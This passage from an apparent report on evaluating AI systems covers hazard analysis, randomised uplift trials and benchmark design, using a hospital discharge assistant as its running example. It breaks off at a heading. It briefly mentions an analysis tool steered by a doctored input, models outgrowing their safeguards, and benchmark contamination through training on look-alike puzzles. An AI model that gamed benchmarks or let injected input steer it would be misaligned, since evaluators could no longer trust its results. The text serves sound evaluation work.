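Some metrics will be hard to use no matter how good the scenario is. Banks file suspicious activity reports to alert the authorities to possible crimes, but it is hard to link a report to what law enforcement does with it. A bank could therefore show that its assistant writes clear reports without learning whether they help catch criminals.

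### The crash in Tempe

Test scenarios drawn from ordinary work can miss accidents caused by several decisions that are each defensible on their own. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019.

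The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added that delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms. They relied on the human operator to step in when the danger was real, but the operator was looking at a phone.

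Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Some months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones. The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such testing.

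A thorough test of pedestrian recognition might have found the labelling problem, but it could not have shown that the braking delay was tolerable only if the operator was attentive, or that hardly anyone at Uber was checking whether operators were paying attention.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposed an accident model for failures of this kind in the early 2000s. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains, the model traces most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems to unsafe interactions and inadequate control. Leveson and John Thomas later built on it to create System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method for finding hazards in advance.

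1. **Losses.** The analyst lists what the people involved stand to lose, then the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. The analyst also draws a boundary around what someone in the system can control. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a firm repairing a roof: it can put a fence around that roof but not around the neighbour's.
2. **Control structure.** A diagram records who or what controls each process. A controller may be a person, an organisation or a program. It acts on the process below it, receives feedback, and relies on a "process model", meaning its picture of how things currently stand.
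3. **Unsafe control actions.** For every action in the diagram, the analyst considers what would happen if the controller failed to take it, took it in the wrong circumstances, took it too early or too late, or kept it up for too long or too short a time.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why a controller might do that. Feedback may be missing, for example, or the controller's picture of the situation may be wrong. Each scenario then leads to a requirement that would prevent it or limit the damage.

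The Tempe crash fits this scheme well. The software braked too late because its model of the road did not include a person crossing there, and Uber's managers lacked feedback on its operators because they rarely looked at the recordings. But analysts can make almost any accident fit a good diagram afterwards, so this does not prove that an analysis in 2017 would have prevented the crash.

### Applying the method to hospital discharge instructions

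Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads a patient's record and drafts take-home instructions on which medicines to take, which symptoms to watch for and when to come back. A doctor approves the draft, and a nurse goes through it with the patient.

The most serious loss is a patient's death or injury after going home. The hospital may also want to avoid exposing private information and wasting staff time. One hazard is that a patient follows instructions that do not match the current treatment plan. Another is that the instructions are right but the patient cannot follow them. The system boundary includes the drafting, the approval, the bedside conversation and any follow-up calls, because the hospital controls them.

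In the control structure, managers set staffing levels and discharge targets for the ward. The doctor edits, approves or rejects the assistant's draft. The nurse explains the approved version, which guides what the patient does at home. Feedback should travel in the other direction, with the nurse seeing whether the patient understands, the doctor seeing new test results, and the managers seeing complaints and readmissions. There is a gap after discharge, when the doctor who approved the instructions may never hear how the patient got on.

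A properly written unsafe control action includes the controller, the action, how the action goes wrong, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. For example, the doctor approves a draft after a colleague has changed the patient's medicines, so the patient goes home with instructions for the old dose. The table links this case and three others to requirements.

| Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Requirement |
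|---|---|---|
| The doctor approves an outdated draft | The assistant wrote the draft at nine, a specialist changed the dose of a blood thinner at eleven, and the screen still showed the draft as ready | The system withdraws a draft whenever the medication list changes and blocks approval until the doctor has seen the changes |
| The doctor stops checking too soon | Earlier drafts were nearly always right, and the ward has to free twelve beds by noon | In trials at normal workload, doctors catch at least 95% of dangerous errors that testers have put into drafts |
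| Nobody corrects the instructions after discharge | A laboratory result arrives the next day and goes to a doctor who is off shift | Every unfinished test has a named clinician, who contacts the patient within 24 hours if the result changes the plan |
| The nurse hands over instructions the patient cannot use | The text is fluent, the patient reads another language, and the patient nods politely | Before leaving, the patient explains the medicines and warning signs in their own words, with an interpreter if needed |

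A benchmark for medical summaries could measure how often drafts agree with the record, which the hospital needs to know. It would not cover any of these four requirements, because its questions don't involve shift changes, tired reviewers or patients going home.

The requirements need different kinds of test. An engineer can check the rule about changed medicines in an afternoon by altering a dose after the assistant drafts its text, then trying to approve the draft. Testing the 95% rule requires a study of doctors working under realistic pressure. To test whether patients understand their instructions, evaluators first need to define understanding, and the four-level framework of Wallach and colleagues would help them do so.

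The requirements should include the doctors' catch rate because a model that makes fewer errors can still put more patients at risk if doctors miss more of them. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a dangerous error and doctors catch 95% of these, so one patient in 1,000 goes home with a dangerous error. If a new model makes half as many errors, but doctors trust it more and catch only 60% of them, that rises to four patients in 1,000, even though the model's benchmark score has improved.

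### What studies of the method have found

Rismani and colleagues applied the analysis to three kinds of AI system. The first was a linear regression model being developed in the Netherlands to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second was a program being developed in Canada that learns how much insulin to give each diabetic patient. The third was the image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin program, the lead researcher met monthly for eight months with two specialists in reinforcement learning (training software by trial and error), one of whom had developed algorithms for insulin injection. For the image generators, the lead researcher held eight interviews and a 15-person workshop.

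The steps carried over to AI, but several needed adapting. An AI system's place in the control structure depended on the organisation around it. The sepsis alert is officially only advice, but if a hospital requires physicians to use it, it constrains their decisions and belongs in the diagram as a controller. The discharge assistant could also become a controller if managers began to question doctors who edited too many drafts.

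The analysis also found that feedback between teams was missing. Developers often train a model on data that other people collected for another purpose, with no way to ask those people questions or report problems to them. A test of the finished model might detect the resulting errors, but it would not identify who could have prevented them.

Rismani and colleagues found a kind of loss scenario in which an AI system gains abilities through retraining, updates or wider use, and its safeguards may no longer be adequate. Traditional analyses seldom consider this because they usually deal with systems whose capabilities are fixed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement from such a hazard: if a deployed model exceeds the capabilities or autonomy its safeguards were set for, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards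 or restrict the model. In the hospital, an update that lets the assistant send prescriptions straight to a pharmacy should stay switched off until someone has repeated the analysis.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to look inside the model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed earlier applications of STPA and concluded that standard practice missed hazards from the development process and root causes within the network. Their extended version, DeepSTPA, covers the development process and examines the network layer by layer, and they tried it on an autonomous emergency braking system. Rismani and colleagues also include development, but they see limited value in drawing the boundary of the analysis tightly around the model, because developers have far more control over the data and the design than over what the network learns. Their approach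 suits a hospital that rents a model and cannot inspect it, while a carmaker that trains its own braking network has more reason to try DeepSTPA.

A more practical weakness of STPA is that it does not estimate how likely anything is. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) contrasts it with failure mode and effects analysis, an older part-by-part technique that does focus on reliability and the likelihood of risks. A hospital using STPA could finish with 80 hazards and need incident records or clinical judgement to decide which to fix first. It also would not turn every hazard into a test. The paper lists operator training, new procedures and periodic audits among the possible outcomes. These will sometimes be cheaper and work better than a test.

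The analysis also takes a lot of expert time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that engineers have mainly used it for safety-critical systems such as aircraft, and proposes using language models to reduce the work. Tools that use language models for hazard analysis then need checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to one such tool and found that it could fail to log a call to the model, email a report while validation errors remained unresolved, or let a doctored system description steer its findings.

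This research gives good reason to believe that the method finds plausible hazards that tests of single components would miss. There is much less evidence that it reduces harm. In the study by Rismani and colleagues, one researcher performed all three analyses, then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Two of the systems were still in development, so nobody could compare the predicted hazards with what later went wrong.

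### Starting from the organisation's objectives

The discharge assistant could meet every safety requirement and still waste money if doctors spend longer correcting its drafts than they used to spend writing instructions. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, released as a public draft on 7 August 2026, starts from the organisation's objectives and covers benefits as well as harms.

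*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the framework's four stages. In the first, "articulate and organize", the hospital would state what it wants to know, such as whether the assistant gets patients home sooner without increasing emergency readmissions. In "define and construct", it would choose its measurements and build the assessment, which it would then carry out in "apply and measure". In "synthesize and interrogate", it would work out what the results mean for the decision to keep, change or drop the assistant.

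This process produces an assessment called a TEVV-Athlon. It consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For its Events, the hospital might plan a fortnight of supervised use on one ward and a session in which pharmacists try to provoke dangerous drafts. Its Tools could include a log of the doctors' edits and a questionnaire for patients. The data could go into Blocks for doctors' time, patients' understanding and errors that reach patients.

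Marks, a risk consultant, likes the absence of a standard list of tests. Organisations can become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without assessing the right risk, and Marks expects pressure to turn this framework into another set of checkboxes. The draft also discusses Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being useful once people treat it as a target. Marks would therefore ask a vendor what its evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what they left out, which are sensible questions for any buyer. Marks's article appeared two weeks after the draft, so Marks is responding to the design without experience of using it.

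If two hospitals use this flexibility to build their own assessments, they may be unable to compare their results, which is the problem Choong and colleagues set out to solve. A hospital that cares only about emptying beds could also follow all four stages and evaluate only how quickly it empties them. Hazard analysis can help prevent this because it begins with what everyone affected could lose. The hospital could use it in the first stage, before choosing its measurements, and then write shared scenarios for the uses it has in common with other hospitals.

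NIST took public comments until 6 October 2026 and asked for examples of testing that the framework does not adequately address, so the final version may differ.

### Who sets the requirements

Under the general testing standard that NIST is also preparing, each organisation defines its own requirements and objectives. This makes sense for a hospital, because it knows its wards better than a standards committee does. But it also lets an organisation that is paying for an AI system, and hoping to save money with it, decide what counts as good enough.

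Governments can also set requirements, but they may not publish them. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that in August the White House had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models without disclosing the document or its metrics. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Secrecy can be justified for individual test questions, since developers could train on them and some might help attackers. Those reasons are much weaker for the requirements a model has to meet. Choong and colleagues argue that even intelligence agencies and hospitals should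 be able to share their general approach and scenarios while protecting sensitive data.

The people affected by a system can take part at several points, and it helps to decide in advance how much say they will have. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, 2026) presents a matrix showing how involved each group is at each stage of a system's life, along with an interview guide for each group. The researchers tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing resources, and interviewed six experts about it. They report that it worked in both organisations and identified problems specific to each tool, though two cases and six interviews are an early test.

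For the discharge assistant, such a matrix might give patients and carers a say over the list of losses, because they know what goes wrong at home. Rismani and colleagues likewise recommend community-based and participatory research for identifying losses. The hospital would have to look beyond the patients who already sit on committees, since those most likely to misread their instructions are probably the least likely to volunteer. Nurses could veto changes to the bedside conversation, and pharmacists could write the faulty drafts for the trials.

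Some people will object, with some justification, that this brings contested values into what should be a technical exercise. Everyone agrees that an aeroplane should not crash, as Rismani and colleagues acknowledge, but there is no such agreement on many harms from AI. The losses they list for the image generators include "loss of creativity" and "loss of diversity", and a reasonable engineer could dispute whether either belongs in a safety analysis.

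Relying on a benchmark does not avoid these judgements, however. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that benchmarks contain assumptions about what a model should be and tend to conceal them. For example, the medical scoring scheme that penalises missed emergencies but ignores needless hospital visits includes a view about whose burdens matter, although the final score looks like a plain fact. A test of long division involves far less judgement than a test of helpful advice, so this argument is strongest for the broad concepts that buyers usually care about.

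Johnson proposes that evaluators describe the range of values a system expresses without prescribing any. That is useful for research, but verification requires a criterion for passing. If some patients want every possible side effect listed and others want a single page they will read, the hospital still has to choose what the assistant prints. It can at least record the choice, the reasons for it and the objections alongside the requirement. A patient who later misses a warning in a long list can then challenge a specific decision. The same record can go into an assurance case, the structured argument that the system is acceptable for its stated use.

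## Testing people and AI together

The hospital can check whether its doctors catch 95% of the dangerous errors in the discharge assistant's drafts by giving them drafts with planted errors and counting how many they miss. To find out whether the assistant improves on how doctors write instructions now, the hospital also needs a comparison group of doctors who work without the assistant.

AI researchers call this kind of experiment a human uplift study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define it in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* as a study that measures how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task. They also call the name a misnomer, because some of these studies find that AI doesn't improve people's performance or even makes it worse.

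### Random assignment

In a randomised trial, the hospital chooses at random which doctors get the assistant. The resulting groups, called arms, then differ only by chance in everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. If the hospital instead compared doctors who had already taken up the assistant with those who hadn't, it could mistake other differences for the assistant's effect, because early adopters may write faster or work on quieter wards.

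The researchers choose which outcome to measure before they start. For the hospital, it might be the share of dangerous errors that reach patients, or the minutes a doctor spends on each discharge. Publishing the plan in advance, known as preregistration, makes it harder to pick afterwards whichever outcome looks best.

The choice of comparison group matters just as much. If doctors already use good templates, a trial whose control group starts from a blank page will overstate the assistant's benefit. Comparing the assistant with last year's version would show whether to upgrade, but not whether the hospital needed an assistant at all.

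Trials of AI can also go wrong in ways that drug trials rarely do. Doctors in the control group may consult a chatbot on their phones, which shrinks the difference between the two groups. The vendor may update the model partway through, so that doctors who join early and late test different products. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and classify the changing product as a problem with little or no precedent in earlier kinds of trial. A hospital can freeze the model version during the study if the vendor agrees. It can also randomise whole wards instead of individual doctors, which limits sharing of the AI between colleagues but takes more participants.

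Some doctors who are given the assistant will ignore it. Researchers usually count them in the AI arm anyway, so the trial measures the effect of providing the assistant. The hospital needs to know this effect because it must decide whether to provide the assistant.

### Complementarity

A trial with two arms shows whether people do better with AI than without it. It doesn't show whether the AI would have done better still without the people. Complementarity covers both comparisons:

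complementarity = joint performance − the better of (people alone, AI alone)

Suppose the airline's staff settle 80% of disputed refunds correctly, the assistant settles 88% correctly by itself, and staff who use the assistant settle 85%. The assistant raises the staff's accuracy by five percentage points, but complementarity is 85 − 88 = −3. If staff with the assistant reached 92%, complementarity would be +4.

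A positive figure is possible because people and software make different mistakes. If the errors in this example were independent, staff and the assistant would both be wrong on only 2.4% of disputes (0.20 × 0.12), and someone who always knew which to believe would settle the other 97.6% correctly. In practice, staff reject some good advice and accept some bad advice, so the joint result depends on how well they can tell good advice from bad.

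A negative figure shows that the present way of combining the staff and the assistant wastes some of what the assistant can do. It doesn't prove that the airline should remove the staff, because the law may require a person to make the decision, or the assistant's rare errors may be much more expensive than the staff's. The subtraction is meaningful only if all the figures come from the same cases, scored in the same way.

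### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Oxford, tested whether language models help members of the public decide what to do about their symptoms.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which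 was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. They chose the right level of care in 56.3%, ranging from 48.8% for Llama 3 to 64.7% for GPT-4o. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these people on the level of care, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

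Across all four arms, people chose the right level of care 43.0% of the time, so complementarity on that measure was about −13 points. The control group could search the internet, so "people alone" here means people with their usual tools, which is the right baseline for a health service deciding whether to recommend a chatbot.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, compared with 94.9% when they were given the whole scenario. One reason is that users left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. People also often left the relevant condition out of their final answer even when the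 model had suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

The models also made mistakes. In a scenario involving a bleed on the brain, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, though only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

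Part of the gap on conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. This gave a model that produced a long list an advantage over people, who named 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller for level of care, which avoids this problem because everyone had to choose one option. Level of care also matters more to patients, who can get the right treatment without knowing the name of their illness.

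Neither of the tests that the researchers ran without human participants would have predicted these results. In the first, they scored the models on 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right, and benchmark scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. In the second, they replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both better than real people. Their results were only weakly related to real users' choices of care and unrelated to the conditions real users identified.

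The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a written description and were not in pain or afraid, so real patients might describe their symptoms better or worse. The data were collected from 21 August to 14 October 2024, so the models are more than two years old. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better. Because the benchmark did not predict users' results in 2024, a higher score alone is weak evidence that the problem has been solved. It would be stronger evidence if a model asked about the onset of every headache.

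### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, the largest trial of people working with AI, had a better result. It took place in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software sorted the scans into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to this arrangement and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

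Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits a method that saves labour, since a health service could adopt it even if it only matched the old standard. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Some of these are tumours that the radiologists missed.

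The AI-supported arm was noninferior to double reading on interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in that arm and 1.76 in the other, or roughly 82 women against 93, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for better detection is stronger. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers at screening, against 73.8% for those without it. Epocrates, a clinical reference service, reports that both arms had a specificity of 98.5%, so AI support did not lead to more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

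The trials differ in too many ways to isolate one cause for why the mammography software helped and the medical chatbots did not, but one plausible reason is how information passed between people and the software. The mammography software receives the whole image every time, whereas the chatbot had to rely on whatever a worried layperson thought to type. The mammography software's output also went to radiologists, who know what to do with a suspicious mark on a scan. Besides advising on each case, the software shifted the second reader's time to the scans most likely to need it.

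The trial had no arm in which the software read scans alone, so nobody can calculate complementarity from it. Radiologists with AI did better than those without it, which is what a screening service needs to know before adopting the arrangement. Whether the software would work with even fewer radiologists is a separate question that is harder to test ethically.

### Developers who would not work without AI

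The next trial also involved experts, and AI slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

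Randomising tasks instead of people suits a small trial because each developer works under both conditions, so the result doesn't depend on which developers are assigned to use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason not to rely on users' own estimates of their productivity.

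The result came from 16 programmers working on code they knew very well, with the tools of early 2025, but many people have quoted it as though it applied to programmers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a LessWrong post, estimated what repeated trials might find if the effect of AI varied between studies as much as effects do in medicine and economics. The plausible results ranged from AI cutting the time taken by 55% to increasing it by 193%. That range depends heavily on the assumption about variation borrowed from those fields, but one small trial still gives only loose guidance about people who weren't in it.

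METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the true effect.

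Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours on their own. Another completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

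This selection can hide a large effect. A developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. If AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other six, it reduces the total from 100 hours to 68. But if the developer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will find no benefit. Randomisation makes the groups within a trial comparable, but it doesn't correct for the people and tasks that never entered it.

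METR therefore thinks that its estimate is probably a lower bound and that developers were getting more help from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. Time had also become harder to measure, because some developers worked on one task while an AI agent worked on another. People with a capable agent also take on jobs they would never have attempted by hand, and comparing hours per task misses the value of those jobs. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median worker reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that figure, and the 2025 trial provides another.

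An average can also hide differences between tasks and people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the follow-up data and found speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall. The analysis deliberately favoured high estimates to explore the effect of selection, so the upper figure is not a best guess. A software company would still benefit from finding out which of its tasks resemble those with larger speedups.

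### Microsoft's test of AI against physicians

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

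This is a more realistic test than a medical exam, because the system has to decide what to ask and which tests are worth their cost. But the AI and the physicians worked separately. Each physician also worked alone, although a hospital would normally send the hardest of these cases to specialists or a team. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, the simulation did not show what would happen to patients.

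The table sets the study beside the trials and shows which of the figures needed for complementarity each one supplies.

| Study and outcome | People without the AI | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean, Payne and colleagues: right level of care | About 43% | 56.3% | About 43% |
| Gommers and colleagues: cancers caught at screening | 73.8% | Not tested | 80.5% |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025: time per task | Baseline | Not tested | 19% longer |
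| Microsoft AI: right diagnosis in very hard cases | 36% | 83% | Not tested |

Physicians and MAI-DxO would complement each other on the hard cases only if they got more than 83% right together. Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that they would. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model only marginally improved physicians' diagnoses. In both, the AI alone did better than the physicians who used it. Those systems are older, and MAI-DxO might give more persuasive explanations. Microsoft has arranged to study it with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. That study could supply the missing results for physicians and MAI-DxO together if physicians there use it and the researchers also record what each would have decided alone.

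### How many participants a study needs

A trial has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from luck. When the outcome is a success rate, a standard approximation for the number of participants in each of two equal groups is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates that the researchers want to be able to tell apart. The 7.85 reflects two conventions. If there is no real difference, the trial should report one only 5% of the time, and if the difference is as large as expected, the trial should detect it 80% of the time.

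| Success rates to tell apart | Participants in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 55 | 110 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 770 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 | 3,124 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 | 864 |

Halving the difference a study is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of participants needed, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a five-point improvement from a 50% success rate takes more than 3,000 people. Detecting the same improvement from 90% takes fewer, since results vary less when nearly everybody succeeds.

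The studies Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Split into two equal groups, 110 people are enough to detect an improvement from 50% to 75%, but too few to reliably detect a much smaller one. The Oxford study, with 600 responses per arm, could reliably detect a difference of about eight percentage points in the level of care. Its finding of "no significant difference" from the control group therefore does not rule out a benefit or harm of a few points, which would matter if millions of people used a chatbot for medical advice.

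Trials that measure rare outcomes must be very large. To confirm that the drop from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 was real, the Swedish researchers would have needed about 590,000 women in each group. This is largely why it is appealing to test only whether AI support is no worse than double reading.

The formula also assumes that every result is independent. If each doctor in the hospital's trial handles 20 patients, a careless doctor affects all 20 results. Even a correlation of 0.05 between one doctor's cases nearly doubles the required number of patients, from 3,124 to about 6,100. METR's 246 tasks came from only 16 people, so those results may not be independent either.

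The cost depends mostly on whose time the researchers have to buy. At the Oxford study's rate of £2.25 each, 3,124 members of the public would cost about £7,000 in payments, plus the researchers' and doctors' time. The same number of developers working for one eight-hour day would cost $1.25 million at $50 an hour, or $3.75 million at METR's original rate. A chatbot company can easily afford the first study, but few hospitals could justify the second for a tool unlikely to improve results by more than a point or two. They would do better to test for a larger effect, give each participant several tasks, or accept a less certain answer.

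### Results that arrive after the model has changed

Critics of these trials complain that by the time a careful study appears, the AI it tested is out of date. The Oxford researchers finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in 2026. The Swedish trial enrolled its last woman in December 2022 and reported on interval cancers in January 2026. METR's results support the complaint. Its estimate for returning developers moved from a slowdown to a speedup within about a year, though selection makes the size of the change uncertain.

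The complaint is weaker for some products and findings than for others. Mammography software has a narrow job, and if interval cancers are the outcome that matters, a trial has to wait for them to appear. The 34.5% success rate can't be assumed to hold for people using a chatbot today, but developers can still use the finding that users leave out symptoms and overlook correct suggestions to decide what to fix, and researchers can use it to decide what to measure next. For a general-purpose assistant that changes every few months, though, a single trial is a poor basis for a lasting decision, and the useful response is to make trials quicker to repeat.

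Much of the delay comes from recruiting participants, getting ethical approval and writing tasks. The hospital could do most of this once by setting up a standing panel. It could enrol 200 doctors, record how well they catch errors without help, and randomly assign them to the old or new assistant whenever the vendor releases an update. It would need new cases each time, because a doctor who has already seen a planted error will find it faster. Panel members would also become more practised at working with AI than ordinary doctors, so the hospital would have to replace some of them each year.

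*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes something similar for programming. Engineers would attempt the same 50 tasks with every new model, with different engineers each time so nobody had seen a task before. If each task took an hour, a round would cost about $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field, which is cheap by the standards of AI companies. With 50 tasks, researchers could detect that a new model halves the time people need, but they would probably miss a five-point change in the success rate.

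In a phased rollout, the hospital gives the assistant to its wards one at a time in random order, and the wards still waiting serve as the comparison group. Every ward eventually gets the assistant, so staff have less reason to refuse to take part, and the hospital learns from a rollout it was going to carry out anyway. Researchers have to separate the assistant's effect from other changes over the same months, such as winter admissions, and the results are harder to interpret if the vendor updates the model partway through. Researchers can also report results in stages, as the Swedish team did when it published the reading workload in 2023, years before it could count the interval cancers.

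METR has since tried repeating a trial with new models in a way that avoids the developers' objection to working without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot METR published on 30 November 2026, randomly assigned every participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. All participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

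Because every developer does the same task, none can hold back the tasks that AI would help with most. But one programming task may not represent a developer's work, and the trial doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. The comparison with no AI may no longer matter much to a company whose developers already refuse to work without it, because the company is choosing between two models. A hospital buying its first discharge assistant still needs a comparison group of doctors who write their own instructions, who will be easiest to recruit before the assistant arrives.

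## Tests that change with the system under test

A vendor may update its model every few weeks, and the hospital cannot assemble 200 doctors each time. Automated tests can run overnight, but a fixed set soon becomes less useful because developers learn what is in it and good models stop making mistakes on it. A list of single questions also doesn't test how an assistant behaves ten minutes into a refund dispute.

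The airline could vary its test by writing new questions as its rules change. A program could pick each question based on the assistant's earlier answers, so that a strong assistant gets fewer easy ones. A second model could play a passenger who replies to whatever the assistant writes. The airline could also pay people to try to trick the assistant and to revise their tricks after every refusal. All of these methods make it harder to compare this month's result with last month's.

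### Writing new questions

A model can't have memorised answers to questions written after it was trained, but new questions give little protection if they closely resemble old ones. The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test reasoning on unfamiliar grid puzzles, kept their test puzzles private but published others of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, describes how a developer could exploit this. The developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train the model on the successful reasoning.

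The foundation believes that something like this happened, perhaps by accident. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number codes for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

For the third benchmark, the designers made the private tasks unlike the public ones. They also compared tasks in pairs. If one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the tasks were probably too similar. The airline can apply the same idea less formally. Changing the date and fare in last month's question hardly makes it new, but a question about a cancelled connection on a partner airline requires different reasoning.

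### Choosing the next question

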